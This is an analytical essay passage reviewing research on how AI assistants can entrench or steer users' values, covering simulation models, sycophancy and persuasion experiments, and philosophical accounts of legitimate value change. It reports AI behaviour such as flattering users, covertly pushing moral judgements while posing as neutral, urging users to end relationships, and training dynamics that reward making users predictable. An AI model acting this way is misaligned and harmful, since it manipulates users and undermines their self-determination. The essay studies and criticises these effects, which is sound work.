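| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

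When α is 0, the assistant has no influence, and the user is 20 steps behind the environment because learning takes time. When α is 0.4 and the record updates slowly, she is 100 steps behind. The record is only about ten steps out of date, but it delays her by a further 80 because it pulls her back at every step and then updates from the position it has pulled her to.

Updating faster, by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4, reduces the lag from 0.20 to 0.08, but no update rate can bring it below the 0.04 she would have without the assistant's influence. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updates could make a real system swing back and forth. A record that follows every remark would also have the fault Lang found in complete deference to the user's latest statement.

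The last column shows why the user gets no warning. She can notice whether the assistant understands her, which depends on the distance between her values and its record. That distance is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. A stronger pull leaves her further behind the world, but her distance from the record stays the same, so the assistant seems to know her just as well. In the model, how often she uses it depends only on this fit. With the default settings, the chance that she uses it is about 99.8 per cent whether α is 0 or 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They model sycophancy as hiding part of the mismatch from her, so she keeps using an assistant even when its record fits her badly.

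The assistant carries out the tasks she delegates according to its record of her values, so those tasks reflect values that are further out of date than her own. At the default settings, her values lag the environment by 0.08, and the values used for those tasks lag it by 0.10.

The lag also grows if the assistant supplies part of what she learns about the world and slants it towards her record. If the assistant supplies half of what she learns, slanted this way, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

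### Sudden changes and slow institutions

Societies also change abruptly, for instance after a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis. Tomašev and colleagues simulated this by suddenly shifting the environment of 1,000 users with assistants and counting the steps until the users' average utility (a score for how well their values fit the environment) returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and the time increased sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. Their equations imply that, with λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the slowest part of the user's remaining distance halves every 14 steps if α is 0, every 32 if it is 0.1, and every 75 if it is 0.4.

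In one simulation with an extreme shock, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while users with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped. But the shock came at step 30 of only 150, and at the default settings the distance between users and the environment would halve about every 89 steps, so the run may have ended too soon to show a recovery. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away. What they call value lock-in is therefore a delay, possibly a very long one. If society stopped changing, users in the basic model would catch up completely.

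With steady drift, a user with an assistant still changes her values as fast as anyone else, only later. This is no longer true when institutions respond to what people value. In another version of the model, the environment moves partly because of outside pressures and partly towards the population's average values. People who lag behind then slow the institutions, and slower institutions give people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions follow people at a rate of 0.05, the same rate at which people learn from the environment, then with α at 0, social norms move at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. They move at a third of that speed when α is 0.1, and at a sixth when α is 0.4.

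Well-connected people can spread the delay. In a network where everyone has a similar number of contacts, giving a tenth of the users outdated records worsens the whole population's tracking by about a tenth. The damage is much greater when a few people have most of the connections and theirs are the outdated records.

### What the model assumes

In the model, success means fitting the environment, whatever the environment is like. If a country's majority turns against a religious minority, the environment moves towards persecution, because people who share the majority's attitude get on better there. A user who keeps her old tolerance then scores badly, and so does the assistant that helped her keep it. Someone ahead of her society, such as an early opponent of slavery, would score badly for the same reason. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that holding to past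 preferences may protect people in some catastrophes. Their result therefore supports the narrower claim that an assistant with an old record slows every kind of change, including change for the worse.

The same difficulty affects their remedy, which is to let α fall when a user is far from the environment and rise again once she has caught up. In their simulations this freed users from an outdated record, but only if λ rose at the same time. Otherwise the record stayed near the old values and pulled users back as soon as α recovered. To apply the rule, an assistant would have to know E, the values that suit its user's society. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need some substitute for that knowledge. Public opinion would be a poor one, because the assistant would reinforce old values less in anyone who disagreed with the majority and keep reinforcing the values of everyone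 who agreed, which would steer people towards conformity.

The model also leaves out lapses. Apart from small random movements and the influence of her neighbours, the user moves towards her record or the environment, so under steady drift, keeping her to an earlier view never helps her. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the total error rises with α at every level, so the weakest possible pull is best. That is correct for the user they describe, but it doesn't show what an assistant should do for someone who asked for reminders because she expected to waver.

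The model also leaves out friction with other people, such as a neighbour telling a user something she hadn't thought of. Instead, users drift towards the average of their neighbours' values. If they all face the same environment, these pulls cancel out and don't change how far the average user lags.

Most importantly, the pull towards the record is an assumption of the model, and it was not tested on real users. Experiments have shown that AI systems can persuade people of views the systems argue for, but a pull towards a person's own earlier values is a different effect, and its strength is unknown. With λ at 0.1, an α of 0.004 would give a lag of about 0.042, hardly more than the user would have without the assistant.

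### What models do with stored preferences

Tests of existing models can at least show whether they treat a user's past choices in the way these mechanisms require. An assistant can only hold a person to what it has learned about her, which may be just a surface pattern in her choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned only that she picks family doctors would keep recommending them, including ones who explain nothing, and might steer her away from a specialist who would suit her better.

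To test for this, the researchers showed nine models 5, 20 or 40 choices that an invented user had made between two AI tools. In every choice, a value and a superficial feature went together. For example, the user might always pick a tool that avoided harm and used formal language over one that promoted justice and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the superficial features, so that the tool that avoided harm was now the informal one, and asked which tool the user would choose. A model therefore had to follow either the value or the superficial feature.

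Across 12,000 such questions, the nine models followed the underlying value only 30 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. All nine scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised their scores somewhat, but they remained below chance.

Because the examples fit both explanations equally well, a model that follows the style hasn't made a logical error. Some people may care more about formal language than about the difference between two duties. But the benchmark's raters generally saw the values as deeper than the styles, and most of us would want an assistant to learn the deeper pattern. An assistant that learned only the surface pattern of the woman's pledge might record a fixed monthly transfer and miss her gratitude to the hospice. It could then preserve the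 habit for years after her gratitude had gone.

Models also apply stored preferences where they don't belong. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) paired everyday requests with details an assistant might remember about the user. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep, and an assistant that relies on the stored preference recommends fast tracks. The models had to classify each preference by whether it should dominate the answer, support it, or play no part.

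When a preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 28 per cent, GPT-5 12 per cent and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6 per cent, even though their instructions were to judge whether each memory was relevant. In a harder test with three to eight irrelevant preferences, people ignored all of them in 75 per cent of cases, the best model in 12 per cent and GPT-5 in none. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, though the smallest model scored lowest when there was only one preference to ignore.

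These four models date from 2025 or earlier, and part of the problem seems fixable. Feng and colleagues had models first work out what a user with given preferences would have meant by a request, which resolved nearly 80 per cent of the failures they had collected from a commercial assistant. The test covered only everyday preferences, but an assistant that brings up a person's taste in music when she wants to sleep may well also bring up her views on charity when she asks about a bonus.

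Giving a model more information about a user doesn't always make it more agreeable. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models the same prompts with and without a short description of an invented user's traits, such as age, education and personality. Another model compared each pair of answers. If the description made no difference, the personalised answer should have ranked higher in half of the comparisons.

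On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised answers were more emotionally validating in 66 per cent of comparisons and more hedged in 70 per cent, but more accepting of how the user had framed her problem in only 27 per cent. Giving the models a description of the user therefore made their answers gentler but also more likely to challenge the user's framing. On 250 moral disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had found the poster at fault, the descriptions softened the tone but didn't change how much blame the models assigned.

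The descriptions had a less welcome effect in debates, where the personalised answers were more open to the user's position in 70 per cent of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl then had one model defend a position for ten rounds against a simulated user. A description alone made no significant difference to how often the model gave in, but the model gave in more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience. They found the same in scenarios where a user's immediate preference conflicted with her long-term goal, with the model increasingly siding with the preference as the simulated user kept pressing.

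These results are evidence against the view that personalisation always entrenches a user's values. A reply that challenges how a user frames her problem gives her a reason to reconsider, and a model that drops her long-term goal under pressure isn't fixing her values in place. But the descriptions listed traits rather than convictions, and every user was simulated. A model given a year of someone's statements about what she owes to others may behave differently from one given only the information that she is 45 and conscientious.

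### Experiments on sycophancy with real users

The most relevant evidence on people's willingness to reconsider comes from Cheng and colleagues' research on sycophancy, published in *Science* in 2026. According to Relational AI, the research covered 11 models and 2,405 participants. The models affirmed users about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving, manipulating or harming someone close to them. After a single interaction with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. Kelley and Riedl, citing an earlier version of the work, add that sycophancy led users to judge their own behaviour as more righteous. The newsletter article *when ai doesnt just erode skills* reports that participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic models. Developers who train models on users' ratings therefore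 have little incentive to remove the flattery.

This is direct evidence that agreement can remove reasons to reconsider, at least for a short time. But the participants were reconsidering their part in a quarrel, which is narrower than their values. Someone can refuse to apologise to her brother and still believe that people should apologise when they are wrong. If she met the same agreement in every quarrel for several years, her idea of when she is wrong might well change, but a single interaction can't show that.

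Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations with AI systems. One study lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the American population on census measures. Sycophantic AI immediately gave users emotional support and reassurance about their worth and abilities, but over time they found dealing with other people more effortful and less satisfying. This fits the argument about frictionless companions better than any of the simulations do. If talking to her sister starts to feel like hard work, a person may do less of it and hear fewer of her sister's objections. However, the researchers were studying how people approach their closest relationships, and a change there need not change people's values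 or keep them from changing.

None of these studies measured whether users' values became entrenched over months. Researchers could do so with existing methods, such as the repeated ratings that Molouki and colleagues collected from students. They would randomly assign people to an assistant that remembers what they say they value or to the same assistant without a memory, then compare how much each group's ratings changed. Random variation in the ratings would affect both groups about equally, so a smaller change in the group with the memory would be evidence of entrenchment. However, the researchers would also need to ask participants whether they had wanted the assistant to hold them to their values.

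## How an assistant can steer a person's values

In one version of the woman's story, her assistant kept listing her charity payments under "optional spending", and by September she no longer saw giving as a duty. This could have happened without anyone intending it. An assistant can change a person's values because someone has told it to persuade her, because its developer's values affect how it answers ordinary questions, because she asks it for moral verdicts and adopts them, or because its training rewarded it for making users easier to please or predict. Researchers know most about deliberate persuasion, although they have mainly measured its effect on opinions about policy.

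### Deliberate persuasion

A company can build a service on another developer's model and instruct it to sell something, win votes or raise money. The company wants a particular act, but the arguments used to get it can also change how a person ranks her commitments. Suppose a charity's chatbot talks to the woman about lives saved per pound. She donates, which is all the charity wanted, but she also starts to think her loyalty to the local hospice is sentimental.

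Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well models persuade when told to. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first two, the models moved people about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the issues and had prepared for about eight hours, managed 8.3 points. Professional canvassers managed 6.9 in the third experiment.

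The models' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. They averaged 294 words a reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had since been coached. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. It isn't clear why, and some possible reasons are more worrying than others. More claims may give a person more good reasons, make it more likely that one of them suits her, or simply make the case look strong.

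In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also did not detect any effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first. So one conversation rarely changes an opinion for good. But a personal assistant talks to the same person every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would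 sustain or compound the effect.

### An experiment on moral judgements

A person can change her mind about a policy without changing her values, for instance because she learned what it costs. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* by asking about right and wrong. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong (average age about 23) and showed each of them eight one-sentence scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved.

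After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. If the participant had given more than 5, it pushed her towards leniency by raising points such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under, or whether the harm could be undone. If she had given less than 5, it pushed her towards strictness by raising foreseeable harm, the duties of his role, or alternatives he had ignored. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was described in its instructions as a neutral ethics coach and was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four scenarios, a control chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the same act again, and 47 of them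 rated it once more 14 to 16 days later.

Only 26 of these people had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to push it up. Their average ratings were as follows:

| | Before | Straight after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, ratings that the chatbot pushed towards leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The effect on punishment was weak and inconsistent. Pushing towards leniency had no significant effect, and pushing towards strictness had a significant effect only at the follow-up.

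Participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from these ratings that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. They may be right, but the ratings are indirect evidence, and it is unclear what someone means by calling a chatbot convincing after talking to it about cats.

The most serious problem with the experiment is regression to the mean. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next. Someone who gives an 8 is probably slightly above her usual rating, so she will probably give a lower one next time, whatever anyone says to her in between. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so chance alone would have moved them the same way. The control average in the table doesn't show this effect because it combines high and low ratings, whose movements cancel out.

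Teng and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Immediately after the conversation, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued against had moved, and the difference from the matching controls was significant in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is fair evidence of an immediate effect. But the control participants had spent the five minutes on another subject and could easily repeat the number they had just given. Going back over the manager's case may itself make someone rate it afresh, and new ratings drift towards the middle. The study could have separated persuasion from reconsideration by having a chatbot discuss the same scenarios without taking sides, or by having it push some ratings away from the middle.

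The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed roughly where they were, which the researchers take as a sign of persistence. But it could equally mean that the control ratings were catching up with them. Comparing the change from the first rating to the follow-up in the two matched groups would settle this, and the researchers don't report that comparison. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although neither change between the second rating and the follow-up was significant.

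Even a lasting change in these ratings may not be a change in values. A one-sentence scenario leaves out almost everything, so a participant who learns to imagine the manager under pressure from his family may judge him less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. If the chatbot had made her care less about fairness, she should also have judged similar cases less harshly, even ones she had never discussed. The eight scenarios would have allowed a rough test, since three involve favouritism: the manager, a judge who takes a friend's case, and a player who passes only to his close friends. Teng and colleagues do not report whether participants who became more lenient about one of these also became more lenient about the others.

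### The developer's values in everyday answers

Most assistants, unlike the chatbots in these experiments, have no instructions to change people's minds. But an assistant that helps with a budget still has to choose where to list charity payments and what to call them. Its developer influences such choices indirectly, through the training data, the people who judge its answers and, in some cases, written rules for its behaviour. Those judges may prefer budgets that put savings first because they think this is prudent. The model then learns this preference, which slightly influences the budgets of everyone who asks it for help.

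Even a slight pull can matter if it never stops. In a model of the kind that Tomašev and colleagues used, a user's own experience might draw her towards one view with a strength of 10 while the assistant draws her towards its developer's view with a strength of 1. She would then settle one eleventh of the way from the first view to the second, and stay there for as long as she used the assistant. Nobody would notice this shift in one person, but the pull moves all of an assistant's users towards the same view, whereas an outdated record holds each user to her own old values. The actual strength of the pull is unknown, and people can discount advice that they find slanted or switch to another assistant.

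Some evidence suggests that an AI assistant's answers can influence people even when it hasn't been instructed to persuade them. A Yale University press release, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), reports that researchers there found that chatbots' summaries of historical events, given in reply to simple questions, can affect readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes the shift as subtle and notes that it can occur even when the question is neutral and the answer accurate. Even an accurate summary of a strike has to start with either the workers' grievances or the damage to the economy, and that choice may affect how readers see the strike.

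Framing can affect decisions as well as opinions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to decide, with a chatbot's help, whether to alter American defence spending. Some used a neutral chatbot, and others used one of two that framed the subject in terms of particular values. The value-framed chatbots led people to significantly different budgets, although the researchers had controlled the content. However, the researchers had designed the framing on purpose and tested it on a single policy. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes an experiment with 299 Republicans and Democrats in which the bias was also deliberate, since the researchers used slanted versions of ChatGPT. Fisher, one of those researchers, told the outlet that engineers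 don't necessarily set out to build biased models, but that their many decisions can skew the models.

Some of these leanings are probably ones that no developer would defend. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". If the woman's assistant favoured inaction, its advice would tend to keep her giving if her transfers were automatic and stop her if she had to make each one by hand. If it favoured "no", it would be inclined to say no both when she asked whether to cancel her pledge and when she asked whether to keep it. The models in that research are more than a year old, and newer ones may lean differently. Neither tendency is a view about charity, but either could affect how much she gives and, in time, how she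 thinks about giving.

### Handing over moral judgements

A user can also invite this influence by asking for moral advice. Suppose she asks whether she was wrong to shout at her brother, and the assistant replies that she was right to set a boundary. She accepts both the answer and the standard behind it. Neither she nor the developer set out to change her values, since she wanted an answer and the developer trained the assistant to be helpful. But after a hundred such questions, the assistant may have considerably shaped her ideas about what relatives owe one another.

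The best evidence on how often people do this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and two other institutions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for their potential to give users false beliefs, to replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or to make them act against their own values. On a set of test conversations, more than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

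For moral judgements, a moderate grade meant that the user regularly relied on the assistant to tell her what was right or wrong. A severe grade meant that she did so systematically, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. If a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assumed, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

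In one group of severe cases, people repeatedly asked Claude whether a partner was manipulating them or whether they had handled a quarrel correctly. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, without asking what the users thought love or commitment required. Some ended relationships based on what Claude said. In another group, Claude assigned percentages of blame for disputes and cheered on users' plans against neighbours, relatives and business rivals. Users nearly always asked for the judgement and rarely disputed it.

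Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because a conversation seldom reveals what a person's values are. They also looked for cases where harm had clearly happened, and found some involving false beliefs (0.048 per cent of conversations) and actions (0.018 per cent). Some people, for example, sent messages Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They found none involving moral judgements in that week's conversations, but they could recognise a case only if the user expressed something like regret before the conversation ended. Someone whose values had changed to match Claude's verdict would have no reason to regret it, so the method would miss the cases where steering had succeeded.

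A person can ask for a verdict without handing over their judgement. People often ask friends "was I wrong?", sometimes to hear how their own view sounds when someone else states it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish between deferring to an adviser and weighing the adviser's reasons for oneself. Deferring only replaces the person's answer with the adviser's, while weighing the reasons may help them understand the question better.

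In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to someone online for $300. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o, arguing for either the selfish or the unselfish option. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read unselfish advice. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT rather than from a philosopher made no detectable difference.

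The second experiment tested whether people follow an assistant because it has earned their trust. First, 490 people gave their view of a dilemma and then asked an assistant called AdviceAI about other problems. It gave half of them sensible advice and the rest absurd advice, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance sessions to a user whose teammates weren't doing their share. When AdviceAI then advised people on the original dilemma, their views moved towards its advice, and the quality of its earlier advice had no detectable effect on how far they moved. In a third experiment, Landes and colleagues found that recommendations with good reasons persuaded people no more than recommendations with no reasons, although obviously bad reasons may have put them off. They conclude that people judge each reply as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough.

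This is worrying if we hope that users' own scrutiny will protect them from an assistant's leanings. The pattern also seems to hold outside Britain. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, a 2026 study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI but still tended to adjust their moral judgements towards the AI's advice. In Landes and colleagues' experiments, though, the researchers chose which side the advice took. A real assistant might set out both sides of the laptop question, and people might then move less, or in no consistent direction. So far, experiments on assistants without an assigned side have dealt with political opinions, not moral advice.

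### Training that rewards pleasing and predicting users

Users seem to like conversations in which they give up some of their judgement. Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average when users showed signs, often by expressing regret, that they had judged or acted against their own values, so people seem to dislike the result when they notice it. Few users rate their conversations, and a rating covers the whole exchange. Ratings also don't show whether users would have preferred a different response. A user who approved of a verdict on her boyfriend, for example, might have liked a good question about him even more.

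If a developer trains an assistant on such ratings, the assistant learns to give whatever answers earn high ones. It can earn approval by giving better answers or by making users easier to please. Someone who wants her assistant to find the flaws in her reasoning will often be disappointed, while someone who has come to value reassurance is satisfied nearly every time. If training counts the ratings a person gives over several months, answers that encourage a taste for reassurance earn more approval later, so training will favour them even if the developer only wanted to satisfy users.

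Training an assistant to predict its users can have the same effect. Suppose the woman accepts half of the assistant's suggestions to donate, in no predictable pattern. The assistant can then predict her next response correctly only 50 per cent of the time. It could be right 90 per cent of the time if she came to accept nine in ten, by always guessing yes, or one in ten, by always guessing no. If training rewards accuracy over a long period, the assistant therefore gains by making her more likely to accept or more likely to refuse, and gains equally either way. Which way she shifts might depend on something as minor as the first charity it suggested.

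Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" when it changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary training, a system's predictions don't affect how people behave, so the system can reduce its errors only by learning more about them. When its predictions do affect behaviour, it can also reduce its errors by adopting settings that make people more predictable.

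Whether a system is rewarded for changing people depends on how the developer trains it. If each prediction is scored separately, against choices people have already made, the system gets no reward for changing anyone. But developers also retrain their systems on recent data, which include behaviour that earlier predictions have influenced. After many rounds, the system may reach what Perdomo and colleagues call a stable point, where it is the best predictor of the behaviour that results from its own use, and retraining changes nothing. The developer would see accurate predictions and no sign of a problem, even though the predictions were accurate partly because people had adapted to the system.

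It is uncertain how far current assistants follow this path, but one test by Sharma and colleagues is mildly reassuring. Developers often train a separate preference model to score answers by how much people would like them, then use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. They then picked the answers that scored highest with a preference model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Picking by score barely changed how often answers took over the user's judgement. This suggests that this preference model neither encourages an assistant to decide for its users, as raw thumbs-up ratings might, nor discourages it. The test covered single answers, so it can't show whether training over months of use would reward changes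 in the users themselves.

Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on how things turn out for people in the long term instead of on how satisfied they are at the time. That would help with advice people come to regret, such as a break-up message they wish they hadn't sent. It would help less if the assistant had changed the values people use to judge the outcome, because training would then reward the assistant for their later approval.

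## When influence on someone's values is legitimate

A developer who wants an assistant to avoid both steering people and entrenching their views has to decide which changes in people's values it should leave alone. Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* and the other posts in the series that an AI system can do wrong by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones. She calls this the value change problem. Her workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, gives three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change.

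### Ammann's account

Ammann uses "legitimacy" to describe how a change in someone's values came about, not whether it was for the better. A person's standards change along with her values, so neither the old standards nor the new ones are a neutral way to judge the result. Ammann borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures rather than on whether its policies are good.

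Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he likes it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same harmless taste, yet most people would object to what happened to Elsa. Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination. Daniel chose what he was doing and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its direction, while the cult's methods badly weakened Elsa's ability to do so.

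A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps suggesting jazz videos. Finley never went looking for jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such feeds can be hard to stop watching. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She offers her account as a starting point.

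Ammann argues that preventing someone's values from changing can also wrong her, though this is less obvious because she keeps the values she had. Ammann imagines a society that systematically stops people from taking up pursuits that might change what they value. Most of us would call it authoritarian, even if it left everyone's present values alone. She argues that it would violate both freedom from arbitrary power, which political philosophers call republican freedom, and self-determination, which the philosopher Charles Taylor describes as the extent to which someone has shaped her own life. She adds that, by Kant's or Rawls's reasoning, anyone who wants to keep this freedom for herself should want it for others, and that Mill's argument from fallibility also supports it.

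These arguments are about power over someone, so they don't imply that every obstacle to a change in that person's values is wrong. A friend who talks you out of joining a monastery has prevented such a change, perhaps legitimately. The methods used to prevent a change need the same scrutiny as the methods used to persuade someone to make one.

Ammann's account of how an AI system might prevent change draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. Once a school measures its pupils by their average grade, teachers and pupils focus on what the grade measures and stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. They then miss experiences that could have shown them the measure was too narrow. Similarly, a recruiter who meets an unusual candidate may realise that the firm wanted something it had never written down. Software that screens applicants by the written criteria will reject that candidate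 every time. An assistant's written record of its user's values can be just as incomplete as those criteria.

Readers of the posts raised several objections. One pointed out that people absorb values from every new social group they join. They hold these values lightly at first, but come to believe them sincerely because pretending is hard to keep up. The reader thought this was fine. Another suspected that employers instil much of our wish for professional success. If they are right, self-determination plays a small part in much ordinary value change. Requiring a high degree of it would therefore make most people's values illegitimate, but dropping the requirement would excuse the cult. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, which helps, but someone still has to say how much self-determination is enough.

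Another reader held that a person's ultimate values should never change, only her ideas about how to serve them. On this view, the woman who nursed her father had valued caring for people all along and merely learned whom to care for. But we can redescribe almost any change of heart this way afterwards, so the redescription wouldn't have helped her assistant decide what to do in September. The reader also conceded that real people aren't coherent enough to have fixed ultimate values.

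### Six tests and four cases

Suppose an accountant who has always put her career first comes to put her family and friends first. This could have happened in four ways:

- She spends a year working abroad, in a town where everyone goes home at five.
- A persuasive friend argues with her about it over many dinners.
- A government that wants more births fills the television channels with dramas and misleading statistics in which women with careers end up lonely.
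- Her assistant gives her only true arguments about the costs of overwork, but it has learned when she is receptive, so it raises them late on bad evenings and never after a success.

The change is the same in each case, so any difference in legitimacy must lie in how it came about. Most people would accept the year abroad and the friend, reject the propaganda, and feel uneasy about the assistant. The table shows how each case does on six possible tests of legitimacy.

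| Test | Year abroad | Friend | Propaganda | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own reasoning was engaged | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The influence was open | Yes, though she barely noticed it | Yes | Sometimes | The arguments were, the timing wasn't |
| She authorised it beforehand | The trip, not the change | No | No | Perhaps |
| She can reverse it | Only while it is happening | Only while it is happening | With difficulty | Only if she notices it |
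| She endorses it afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other influences stayed available | Partly | Yes | Hardly | Yes |

The reasoning test favours the assistant over the year abroad. The accountant thought hard about every argument her assistant gave her, whereas abroad she mostly absorbed a way of life over lunches and could hardly say what convinced her. But reasoning doesn't protect her from the propaganda, because someone can reason carefully from a misleading statistic. Sharma and colleagues used a working version of this test to grade conversations with Claude. They didn't count it as distortion if users thoughtfully integrated the assistant's perspective and felt that the new view was authentically their own. They also excluded cases where the assistant helped users articulate values they already held, or where users adjusted their values after it corrected a factual mistake. The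 accountant would probably meet the first condition, but she didn't choose which considerations to think about, or when.

A test of openness comes closer to explaining what seems wrong with the timing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists covertness as one of four aspects of manipulation, along with incentives, intent and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. Propaganda, for example, can be entirely open, and a poster with the ministry's crest on it can still influence people through repetition. The assistant's developer could also pass the test by disclosing the timing on a settings page, which would change very little.

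A stricter version of the test is whether the influence would still work if she understood it at the time. The friend's arguments probably would. If the assistant told her that it was raising the subject now because she was tired and more likely to agree, she would presumably discount what it said. This version handles the four cases better than any test in the table, but it only covers influences that someone could explain to her. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants talked to a language model that acted as a thinking partner and did not name any values or argue for anything. Their value priorities still shifted towards personal concerns, by about as much as in experiments designed to change people's values. The shift had faded by the next task, unlike the changes that Teng and colleagues reported after two weeks. But it was strongest while participants were forming their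 judgements, and a decision made during such a shift, such as resigning from a job, can outlast it.

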